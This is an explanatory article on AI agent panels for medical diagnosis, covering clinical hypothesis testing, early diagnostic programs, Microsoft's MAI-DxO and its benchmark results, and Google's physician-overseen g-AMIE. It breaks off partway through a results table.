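# AI agents as a diagnostic team with a human making the final decision

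## What a diagnostic team does and how the idea reached AI

Some AI systems for hard decisions copy the way a hospital handles a difficult case. Several programs work on the same problem in different roles. One may supply specialist knowledge while another proposes explanations and a third looks for evidence against the leading explanation. A person then makes the final decision and may reject everything the programs proposed. Most of these systems are medical, as is most of the research on them, although designers have tried similar arrangements in emergency response, military command and intelligence analysis. Clinicians have long divided work this way, and computer scientists were building machine versions in the 1970s.

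### Diagnosis as hypothesis testing

A symptom seldom points to one disease. The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) points out that medicine recognises thousands of diseases, but patients can present with only a limited number of symptoms. Fatigue, for instance, fits many diseases. A clinician therefore starts with guesses and tests them.

The National Academies describe diagnosis in four steps, following research on physicians' reasoning that began in the 1970s. The clinician first gathers cues by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests or asking a colleague. She then forms several candidate explanations, checks each cue against each candidate, and considers whether the evidence as a whole confirms one of them. If it does not, she repeats the steps. The ranked list of candidates is the differential diagnosis, and the sequence of questions,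 examinations and tests is the work-up. The clinician uses the current list to choose her next question and revises the list after each answer.

A useful test is one whose result would differ from one candidate to another. Two numbers describe how well a test does this. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the disease is present, and specificity is the probability of a negative result when it is absent. Bayes' theorem combines them with p, the probability that the clinician gave the disease before the test:

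P(disease | positive result) = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 10% and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. A positive result raises the probability of disease to 50%, which gives the clinician a reason to order another test, while a negative result lowers it to about 1%, which nearly rules the disease out. Most clinicians never do this calculation, as the National Academies acknowledge, but its logic still helps them judge whether another test is worthwhile.

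At some point the clinician has to stop testing and choose a treatment. The physician Jerome Kassirer, whom the committee quotes, held that certainty in diagnosis is unattainable and that the task is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose a treatment well. How much is enough depends on the harm that the treatment, further testing, or delay could do. For a tear in the aorta or a clot in the lung, the threshold for acting is low because a late diagnosis can kill. The committee also cites a 1983 decision analysis about a 90-year-old lawyer, still in practice, with a new nodule in his lung. Cancer was likely and a biopsy carried a high risk of death, so the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating him without one. Even an accurate ranking of diseases is not enough to make that decision, which also depends on risk and what the patient wants.

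Experienced clinicians often skip the list and recognise a disease at once, as with Lyme disease and its bull's-eye rash. This works well for typical cases but less well for unusual ones, which need slower reasoning. According to research that the National Academies review, skill at testing hypotheses does not explain the gap between experts and novices. Knowledge of diseases and experience with patients matter a great deal, which is one reason to bring in a specialist rather than think harder.

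Two errors can cut the diagnostic process short. Premature closure is accepting the first explanation that fits the facts without considering others, and anchoring is holding on to an early explanation after the evidence has turned against it. The National Academies illustrate anchoring with a patient whom an emergency physician admits with a diagnosis of heart failure. The hospital physicians who take over pay too little attention to new findings that suggest another disease. The case would also show premature closure if the emergency physician had settled on heart failure as the first explanation that fitted, without considering what else might. The remedies differ somewhat, since premature closure calls for considering more diagnoses and anchoring calls for someone who will press the contrary evidence when it arrives.

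### What the human team adds

The committee objected to the common picture of diagnosis as happening inside one physician's mind. In the National Academies' account, the patient and family are at the centre of the team. Around them are the diagnosticians (physicians, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses), and then the nurses, pharmacists, laboratory scientists and others who support the work. Membership changes as the case develops, but often one clinician still has to put the information together and tell the patient the result.

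The other team members most obviously contribute knowledge. By one estimate from 2004, a primary care clinician would need to read for 627.5 of the roughly 730 hours in a month to stay up to date. Primary care clinicians also report uncertainty about which laboratory tests to order in about 15% of diagnostic encounters. Pathologists and radiologists can advise on which test to choose and what the result means for a particular patient. Vanderbilt University provides this advice through a standing diagnostic management team, which helps clinicians select tests and adds an interpretation to the report.

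Colleagues also add new candidates to the list. A pharmacist may see that a symptom is the side effect of a drug, or of two drugs together, and a laboratory scientist may notice an abnormality in a specimen that suggests a disease nobody suspected. A consultant can also reject the working diagnosis, and nurses, who see the patient for longer, can report that the illness is not following the course expected from it.

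A team can also pass errors along. The committee notes that a wrong decision at triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, can anchor the clinicians who see the patient afterwards. Similarly, in the heart failure case, the label stayed with the patient from one department to the next.

The most formal version of the team is the multidisciplinary team meeting, where clinicians from several specialties discuss a case and agree on a diagnosis or plan. The National Academies call it a treatment planning conference, and in American cancer care it is usually called a tumor board. Surgeons, medical oncologists, radiation oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses may attend. Typically, the treating clinician presents the patient's history, the radiologist reviews the images and the pathologist describes the tissue. The group then discusses what the findings mean and agrees on a recommendation,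 which the treating clinician takes back to the patient. Some meetings are held to diagnose a complex case, and others to compare treatments for a known cancer.

These meetings are popular, but it is less clear whether they help patients. Several studies cited by the National Academies found that review at such a meeting changed a small percentage of initial cancer diagnoses, but a study across many sites found no significant improvement in the quality of care. The committee called the evidence inconclusive. It did cite one encouraging study of diagnosis itself, in which medical students made fewer errors in teams than alone, but otherwise relied on research about treatment teams, aviation and nuclear power. Anyone who models an AI system on the hospital team is therefore copying a practice whose benefit is plausible but only partly measured.

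### Machine versions before language models

The first influential machine of this kind was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed in the 1970s during a five-year research effort funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One stretch of sound can fit several words, much as a symptom can fit several diseases. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, presents the program both as a solution to that problem and as a general framework for independent processes to solve problems together.

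The framework divided the work among specialist programs, or "knowledge sources", each with expertise in one area, such as the sounds of English or its grammar. They communicated through a shared store, the blackboard. When something appeared there that a knowledge source could use, it could add a hypothesis or revise an existing one. A program that worked on sounds might post two candidate words, and a program that worked on grammar might then raise or lower the rating of each. A scheduler chose which knowledge source ran next. The earlier Hearsay-I had followed the most promising interpretation and backtracked when it failed. Hearsay-II instead let competing partial solutions coexist on the blackboard, as a differential diagnosis does with possible diseases. Erman and Lesser stressed this feature in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*.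 But no person took part in turning the sound into an interpretation.

Leaving the person out was harder in medical programs. At the University of Pittsburgh, the internist Jack Myers, the computer scientist Harry Pople and Randolph Miller, then a medical student, built INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across all of internal medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that the program's knowledge base listed an average of 85 findings for each disease. Each finding had one score from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease and another from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. A physician spent 60 to 90 minutes on each case, translating it into terms from the program's vocabulary of some 5,000 findings, typing them in, and watching the program work toward a conclusion.

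Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, turned against this arrangement, in which the physician supplies the case and waits for the machine to return a diagnosis. They believed that early developers had built an overambitious idea of decision support into their systems, and that this had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. They had worked on such a system and were reporting their own change of mind, not a measurement. Still, the reason Miller later gave is hard to dismiss. Few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so a machine that takes over the entire work-up makes little use of what they already know.

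The Pittsburgh group's next program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a set of tools that answered in seconds or minutes. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it produced 135 ranked possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart at the top. The physician could also enter her own diagnosis for QMR to criticise. The program then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the findings it predicted but the patient lacked, and the unchecked findings that would be good to check next. A challenger, which is an agent instructed to look for evidence against the leading explanation, now supplies something close to the second list.

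Perry Miller, a different Miller, had already built a whole system around criticism at Yale in the early 1980s. Physicians using his program, ATTENDING, described the patient and the operation, then entered their intended anaesthetic plan. The program wrote a critique that set out the plan's risks and compared it with alternatives. This reverses the order of the Greek Oracle, because the physician has to think first. The machine's opinion cannot anchor a plan that already exists, although a physician who has committed to a plan may be slow to give it up.

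Later designers combined the blackboard's many specialists with a user who stays involved. *Un système multi-agents d'aide à la décision clinique fondé sur des ontologies* (Shen, Jacquet-Andrieu and Colloc, 2020) describes one such clinical system, which works without a language model. A supervisor agent follows a fixed chart of stages from diagnosis through prognosis and treatment to follow-up. At each stage it offers the task to specialist agents, and each agent checks the task against a description of its own knowledge to see whether it can take part. Those that join share the supervisor's working memory, which serves as the blackboard. The supervisor also handles the dialogue with the user, and an agent drops its task when the user validates a solution or time runs out.

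Their example is acute diarrhoea, with eight possible diagnoses. In one case, a man of 60 has had more than ten liquid stools a day for eight days, with high fever and dehydration, after treatment with the antibiotic ampicillin. A stool culture finds the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. The system classifies the case as severe bacterial diarrhoea, marks it as life-threatening, and recommends hospital admission and the antibiotic vancomycin. Three such cases illustrate how the system works but don't measure its accuracy. Shen and colleagues argue that a clinical system needs this supervision to reach a useful result in time, but they acknowledge that the supervisor's interface can become overloaded and that the agents lose some of their autonomy.

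### Agents, panels and orchestrators

In Shen's system, people had to write out the stages and the knowledge in advance. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, removes much of that labour. It can read a case and reply in ordinary prose. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it also does at least one of four things: it works in several steps, with earlier results affecting later ones; it calls on outside tools or databases; it keeps a memory of the task between steps; or it coordinates several roles. A chatbot that answers one medical question does not qualify. The same model becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program lets it request a laboratory result, read the result and revise its list of possible diagnoses.

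Today an agent is usually a language model with instructions and tools that carries out one role in a larger task. A role instruction, which is text the model receives with the case, defines the role. One role might be to act as a cardiologist and propose cardiac explanations, and another to find facts that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain. A panel is a set of agents that work on the same case in different roles. Its members may all run on the same model, so they can have the same knowledge and the same gaps, unlike a radiologist and a pharmacist in a hospital, who know different things because they trained differently.

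The orchestrator decides which agent acts next and combines their outputs. It may be an ordinary program with fixed rules, like the chart of stages in the French system, or another language model that chooses each step as it goes. In a simple panel, it sends the case to an agent that drafts a differential diagnosis, passes the draft to a challenger, returns the objections for revision, and stops when the list stops changing or it reaches a limit on rounds.

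Actual systems coordinate their agents in different ways. Among those that Xu and colleagues review, PathChat+ and CPathAgent examine microscope slides too large to process all at once in full detail. A supervisor agent looks at a low-resolution overview, forms hypotheses, and sends other agents to enlarge particular regions. In CARE-AD, agents specialising in different domains read years of clinical notes for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The system mainly combines their findings into one estimate of risk, which is closer to a vote than to a discussion.

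The number of such systems has grown quickly. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies published since 2022 and found that most of the evidence still comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert assessments. Researchers regularly report whether a system's answer was right, but they less consistently examine how clinicians oversee the system or how it affects their work.

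That gap matters because the clinician's role is the least settled part of the design. Xu and colleagues hold that clinical systems must let clinicians review the output and keep final authority, but that authority can take very different forms. INTERNIST-1's user typed in information and waited for the program's answer. ATTENDING's user had to enter a plan before the program responded. Among recent designs, Microsoft's MAI-DxO completes the work-up and reaches a diagnosis by itself, while proposals for a triad of patient, clinician and AI keep the physician in charge of the consultation. Some designers want a physician to approve a case that the agents have prepared. Others want the physician to lead the agents' discussion or to contribute one judgement among several, and a few would leave certain decisions to the machine.

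## Agent panels that reach a diagnosis by themselves

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) returns to the arrangement that Miller and Masarie rejected in 1990, in which the machine does the whole work-up and the physician receives a diagnosis. The physician has far less to do than INTERNIST-1's user did, because MAI-DxO starts from two or three sentences about the patient and requests everything else itself.

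Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They justify the design by arguing that no physician can master all of medicine, which is why hospitals divide it between generalists and specialists. In their view, a large language model combines the generalist's range with the specialist's depth, so it can consider a rare cancer and a drug reaction at the same time, without a referral.

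Patients also don't arrive with their findings sorted. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that perfect scores on multiple-choice questions did not reflect the real world. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Lapid quoted him as saying. Whoever writes such a summary has already decided which questions to ask. If a physician never asks about a possible poisoning, agents that read only her notes are unlikely to find it, while a panel that runs the work-up can ask the patient about it.

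King's other reason is the shortage of physicians. In Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, he says the biggest problem in health care is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. A panel that needs a physician's attention at every step does little to close that gap, but one that finishes the work-up alone could help a clinic with no specialist nearby. Nori and colleagues also envisage triage by smartphone, if regulators and safety tests allow it.

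King told Fortune (2025) that doctors "aren't going anywhere", because AI cannot replace human connection or an understanding of what patients need. On this view, the physician doesn't have to produce the diagnosis but still explains it, chooses the treatment with the patient, and may reject the panel's answer.

### One case, step by step

In the 2025 version, a single language model plays all five members of the panel. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each, and updates the list after every new finding. The updates follow the logic of Bayes' theorem, but the probabilities are the model's own estimates. Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out findings that contradict the leading diagnosis, and suggests tests that could disprove it.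 Dr. Stewardship asks whether a cheaper test would give the same information and can veto an expensive one that is unlikely to help. Dr. Checklist checks in the background that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The five roles then debate until they agree on one of three actions: asking the patient questions, ordering tests, or committing to a diagnosis. The panel commits only if its certainty has passed a threshold, and it cannot take the diagnosis back. The designers can also switch on a budget tracker, a separate call to the language model that estimates the cost of the work-up so far and of each proposed test. The panel can cancel a test after seeing its estimated cost.

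*Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026. Punto Informatico's account mentions an agent that questions the patient, another that requests tests and a third that disputes the others' conclusions. The later version therefore keeps the challenger role and still takes the cost of tests into account.

Nori and colleagues printed a full transcript of one case, which shows what each role does. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the case on 26 June 2025, and the researchers ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, so the model could not have learned the published answer in training. The opening text described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. She had thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels.

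In its first two turns, the panel asked ten questions about her symptoms, medicines, past procedures, joints, surroundings and family, and ordered no tests. One answer listed desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine production. In the third turn, the panel asked why she was taking it and whether she had been scanned recently. It learned that she had a hormone disorder that makes the body lose water, and that her scan reports described thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

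On the fourth turn the panel ranked its candidate diagnoses. The first was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in several organs. The others were Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and lymphoma. The panel chose a blood test for the antibody IgG4 as the decisive test, because a marked rise would strongly support IgG4-related disease. Dr. Test-Chooser added some cheap routine blood tests. Dr. Challenger noted that disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that the antibody test was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approved the order.

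The antibody level was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86, so the panel moved IgG4-related disease down to third place and Erdheim-Chester up to first. It ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a genetic test on the biopsy sample. The panel decided in advance that foamy cells with one protein marker and without another would establish Erdheim-Chester, while signs of lymphoma in the biopsy would make lymphoma the leading diagnosis. The biopsy showed foamy cells with the expected markers, and the X-rays showed the matching hardening of bone in both legs.

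A physician reading this transcript can follow the reasoning and see which result changed the ranking. Dr. Challenger contributed little, since it named evidence that could overturn the ranking but did not change the first set of tests. Nori and colleagues found more striking differences when they read cases where the panel and the same model working alone had disagreed.

In one of these, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests and visits. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, raised the possibility in its first round that the patient had taken a poison in hospital, and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test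 supported the diagnosis, and the work-up cost $795.

The useful idea came from Dr. Hypothesis, so the case is better evidence for keeping a broad list than for arguing about it. Nori and colleagues report that in other cases the panel looked for contrary evidence and changed direction, which they attribute partly to the challenger. But they chose which cases to inspect, so we cannot tell from them how much any one role contributes. Studies that compare panels with and without an appointed challenger are better suited to measuring that.

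### How SDBench marks a diagnosis

The transcript comes from the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, which the same researchers built to test MAI-DxO. SDBench gives the model a short opening text and makes it ask for the rest, whereas earlier tests of medical AI usually provided the whole case at once. Its 304 cases were published consecutively between 2017 and 2025 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, where an expert reasons through a difficult case before colleagues learn the answer.

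A separate language model, the gatekeeper, plays the patient and the hospital. It has the complete case file, including the final diagnosis, and physicians wrote the rules for what it may disclose. It gives a scan result only if someone orders the scan. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

Physicians and models often ask for information that the published case doesn't include. At first the gatekeeper replied that the information was not available, but this revealed that the original doctors had not pursued that question. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Neither a physician nor a panel working on the case can tell an invented result from a real one.

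Invented results make the benchmark workable but probably easier than diagnosing patients in a hospital. For the 63-year-old woman, the gatekeeper had access to the correct diagnosis when it invented the antibody level, biopsy and X-rays that settled the diagnosis. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a real blood test can be normal in someone who has the disease, but an invented result that agrees with the case file seldom misleads. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight as possible problems and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. However, they were looking for hints, not checking whether invented tests are wrong as often as real ones. The physicians who were tested on the benchmark had the same advantage, so this affects the absolute scores more than the gap between people and machine.

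Another language model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 means the core disease is right but a detail is missing or slightly off, and treatment would remain largely the same. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. Physicians checked the judge by marking 112 diagnoses themselves, half from the most accurate version of the panel and half from people. Their marks agreed strongly with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two markers always agree, was 0.70 for the panel's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge's score was too strict.

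The benchmark also totals the cost of each diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and each test is priced from a large American health system's 2023 list. Counting costs discourages a panel from ordering every available scan, but cost is only a rough substitute for a test's other drawbacks. A $2,000 scan and a $2,000 biopsy count the same, even if only the biopsy could cause bleeding. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider risk, discomfort, delay and local availability.

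### Accuracy and cost

The results in *Science* give the design its strongest support. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 journal cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 cases from an emergency department, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Microsoft says the system's tests cost an estimated third to half as much as those the physicians ordered. The company announced the work in a post titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

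The emergency cases are more ordinary than the journal cases, which editors choose because they are hard and instructive. They come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. According to Libnanews' *Diagnóstico médico*, the researchers took 488 patients whom the hospital admitted after an emergency visit, set 163 aside for development and used the other 325 for the published results. Each patient had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and none had gone straight to resuscitation. However, the set leaves out people whom the hospital sent home, many of whom had nothing seriously wrong.

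Hospital records are also a less reliable source of correct diagnoses. Physicians checked 71 of the cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If those 71 were typical, many unchecked cases also have a wrong reference diagnosis. A panel that diagnosed one of those cases correctly would be marked wrong, so no system could score close to 100%.

Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model. Given only a short plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases at about $8,400 a case, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Running it inside MAI-DxO cut that cost by about $3,000 and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The newer GPT-5.5 improved much more, from 72% to almost 87% at a slightly lower cost, as Punto Informatico reports, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to nearly 69%.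 On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at similar cost.

In the benchmark, these dollar amounts are the estimated price of visits and tests. Some press accounts describe them as the cost of running the AI, but Nori and colleagues put the computing cost at about 15 cents a case in 2025.

Microsoft responds to the small margins by arguing that gains naturally shrink as a model nears the highest possible score, and that MAI-DxO aims to improve both accuracy and cost. The first argument is plausible for the emergency cases, given the errors in their answer key. The second fits the journal cases, where costs with GPT-5 fell by more than a third, but not the emergency cases, where there was no meaningful saving. For a hospital choosing a system today, the figures support letting a strong model conduct the work-up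 more clearly than they support structuring it as a panel. Judging the panel structure requires the wider evidence on numbers of agents.

The 2025 preprint used older models, mainly o3, but it shows most clearly how accuracy and cost trade off. The designers could run the panel with or without a budget. They could also run several panels on one case and have another panel choose among their answers, a configuration they called the ensemble.

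| 2025 preprint | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

When given a budget, the panel matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost. Raising accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% tripled the panel's cost. The ensemble's cost includes every test that any of its panels ordered, with duplicates counted once, so a real patient would have to undergo all of them.

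Two other configurations ordered no tests. One answered from the opening text alone, and the other could only question the patient, which was charged as a single visit. Nori and colleagues also reran the 56 newest cases and had the panel make one request at a time instead of several together. Accuracy stayed at 83.9% and the cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, presumably because each result could make the next test unnecessary. They still kept batching requests because clinicians told them that patients would rather give blood once.

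### Other panels that settle the diagnosis themselves

MAI-DxO uses the same five roles for every case, from a sore throat to a rare disease. Its thin margin on the emergency cases suggests that some patients don't need a panel. In MDAgents, which Kim, Park and colleagues presented in 2024, a moderator agent first decides whether to use one by classing the question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single agent in the role of a primary care clinician answers simple questions. For moderate ones, the system recruits several specialist agents, who discuss the case over a number of rounds until they agree, much as in a multidisciplinary team meeting. The most complex questions go to a series of teams. The first team makes an initial assessment, later teams go into more depth, and each passes a written report to the next. A final agent then gives the answer.

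Kim and colleagues tested MDAgents on ten sets of medical questions, and it had the best score on seven, with gains of up to 4.2% over the best earlier method. The approach saves computing on easy questions and keeps longer discussions for cases that may benefit from them. It also depends heavily on the moderator's first judgement of complexity. Complexity is often apparent only after the work-up has begun, since an ordinary headache and a bleeding aneurysm can start with the same complaint. If the moderator classes the aneurysm as simple, the case goes to one agent, with no other agent to challenge its diagnosis. The tests could show little of this danger because most of the questions already included the relevant facts.

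The Multi-Agent Conversation framework, which Chen, Yi and colleagues published in 2025, uses a single form of discussion, led by a supervisor agent. Several doctor agents read the case and give their opinions in turn. The supervisor comments on their proposals, draws out disagreements, and ends the conversation when the doctor agents reach a consensus. The framework then produces a diagnosis and a list of recommended tests.

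Chen and colleagues tested their framework on 302 rare disease cases, each presented in two forms. The first contained what a physician might know at an initial consultation, and the second added the results of later tests. The framework did better than GPT-4 alone on both, and the best arrangement had four doctor agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4. The framework could recommend a test but, unlike MAI-DxO, could not obtain the result and continue.

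The supervisor resembles the senior physician who chairs a hospital meeting, except that it runs on the same model as the agents it supervises. It can detect that one agent has ignored a finding in the text, but it is less likely to correct an error about a disease when all five make it. In all three designs, the system also decides when to stop, and a person who receives the answer sees that the agents agreed but not how easily.

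### Limits of the comparison with physicians

The physicians in these studies were generalists working alone. The 2025 group was 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them solved 41%. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist or a team, but neither study included specialists or teams.

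Nori and colleagues admit this, but reply that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master such a range of cases. They leave open whether an AI should be compared with one physician or a hospital team. Their comparison with single physicians is fair for a remote clinic with one generalist, but not for a teaching hospital, where the panel would replace or assist a group of specialists whose score nobody has measured. The lack of a comparison with a team is harder to excuse because the designers modelled the system on a team of physicians.

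The 2025 study also barred the physicians from using search engines, language models or other online sources, because the original cases and their answers were online and some search engines now show AI summaries. Fortune noted that physicians can normally consult textbooks and colleagues, and that being unable to do so could have lowered their scores. The *Science* study allowed reference materials, and its physicians scored 36.1% on the journal cases, compared with 19.9% in 2025, though both scores were far below the AI's. References may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because the 2025 group saw only the 56 newest cases.

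Written cases also leave some of the physician's skills untested, because nobody could see the patient's colour, hear a hesitation before an answer, or press on the abdomen. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) makes the similar point that real care depends on communication and on details missing from prepared files. A physician who relies on such signs loses more from a text exchange than a language model does.

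The journal cases also included only ill patients, so the study could not measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of disease in healthy people, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The emergency set hardly helps, since the hospital had admitted everyone in it. A panel that is good at finding rare diseases could do harm in a general practice if it also looked for them in people who only needed rest. By the formula in the previous section, a positive test for a very rare disease is usually a false alarm, even if the test is good.

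No physician used the system, which is the most serious omission for the question of who should make the final decision. In the preprint, each case went to either a physician alone or an AI alone, and the comparisons published in 2026 are again between MAI-DxO and physicians working individually. These comparisons show that the panel gives the right answer more often, but not what happens when a physician receives that answer and may reject it.

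At 83.2% accuracy, the panel gets about 253 of the 304 journal cases right and 51 wrong. A physician who reviews its answers helps if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones about five to one, she has to correct wrong answers at more than about five times the rate at which she overrules right ones. A physician who would have solved about a third of the cases alone may or may not manage that. Advocates of the autonomous panel can fairly argue that those who think her review improves the result now have to prove it, but the benchmark doesn't settle the question.

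She also has less left to decide by the time she sees the answer. For the National Academies' 90-year-old lawyer, the hard choice was whether to do a biopsy at all. MAI-DxO approved a biopsy near the 63-year-old woman's kidney because its rules required proof from tissue. That step took one line of text on the benchmark, but in a hospital a clinician would have to authorise the biopsy and the patient would have to consent. A panel that completed the work-up alone would make several such choices before anyone could make the final decision.

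### The planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess

After testing MAI-DxO on archived cases, Microsoft intends to test it with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records supplied the emergency cases. Lapid reports that the next step is to test the system on triage in the emergency department's waiting rooms. According to Inc. Russia, patients will receive their usual care, from triage to the decision on discharge, and those who consent will also receive MAI-DxO's recommendations, which the researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions.

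According to Libnanews, patients will deal with the system directly. This would remove the gatekeeper, with its complete file and clinical language. Real patients forget the names of their drugs and leave out what embarrasses them, as the man who drank hand sanitizer might have done if nobody had asked. The study could therefore show how much of its accuracy the panel keeps in ordinary conversation. It would provide less evidence of how the system performs at other hospitals, because the emergency cases already came from this hospital.

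As of late October 2026, Microsoft had announced the study but reported no results. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, nevertheless expects major deployments in 2027. The study may not show whether physicians decide better when they see the panel's answer, which will matter once the system is deployed. If the doctors decide as usual while the system gives its advice in parallel, the researchers will learn how often the two agree and, where the true diagnosis later becomes clear, which was right. To measure the effect on physicians' decisions, they would have to give the panel's answer to some physicians and withhold it from others.

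## Agents that prepare the case for a physician to approve

Many designers want agents to prepare the case and a physician to authorise every diagnosis and treatment before it takes effect. The agents may interview the patient, organise the findings and draft a plan. MAI-DxO, by contrast, chooses the tests and commits to a diagnosis before any physician sees the case.

One reason for requiring a physician's approval is legal. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* points out that diagnoses and treatment plans for individual patients are regulated activities, so licensed professionals must approve them before the patient hears of them. Clinics also have long experience with this kind of oversight. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants see patients with considerable autonomy, while a physician oversees them and remains accountable for the patients' care. *Towards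 physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar role for an AI system.

The other reason is to save physicians' time. At the French company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the medical chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. Such supervision is thorough, but the number of available physicians limits the number of conversations. Vedadi and colleagues therefore propose asynchronous oversight, in which the physician reviews the case after the interview, at a time she chooses. She no longer has to take the history, but still decides what the patient is told.

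### From the interview to the physician's approval

The system is called g-AMIE, short for guardrailed AMIE. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations by text. The guardrail bars g-AMIE from giving individual medical advice, which covers any diagnosis of the patient's condition and any test, treatment, referral or lifestyle change recommended for that patient.

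A dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases. It first asks about the main complaint, medical history, medicines and family. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it has learned and uses it to decide whether to keep asking. In the second phase, it drafts a differential diagnosis, which it doesn't show the patient, and asks questions that could distinguish between the possible conditions. It moves on when it is confident enough or reaches a limit on turns. In the third phase, it gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

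A separate guardrail agent checks every reply for medical advice before the patient sees it. The dialogue agent is already told not to give advice, but a worried patient may press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. If the guardrail agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts per turn. When one patient asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

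A third agent then writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: subjective (what the patient reported), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the differential diagnosis) and plan (the next steps). The agent writes the parts in that order, so it summarises the evidence before drawing conclusions from it. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient.

The overseeing physician works in a screen called the clinician cockpit, which its designers developed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. No agent has the job of arguing against the finished diagnosis, so that job also falls to the physician.

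### The simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 written scenarios, with actors playing the patients. Each actor went through the same scenario with g-AMIE, with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed each case in the cockpit without knowing who had interviewed the patient, and another group of physicians rated the results.

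| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
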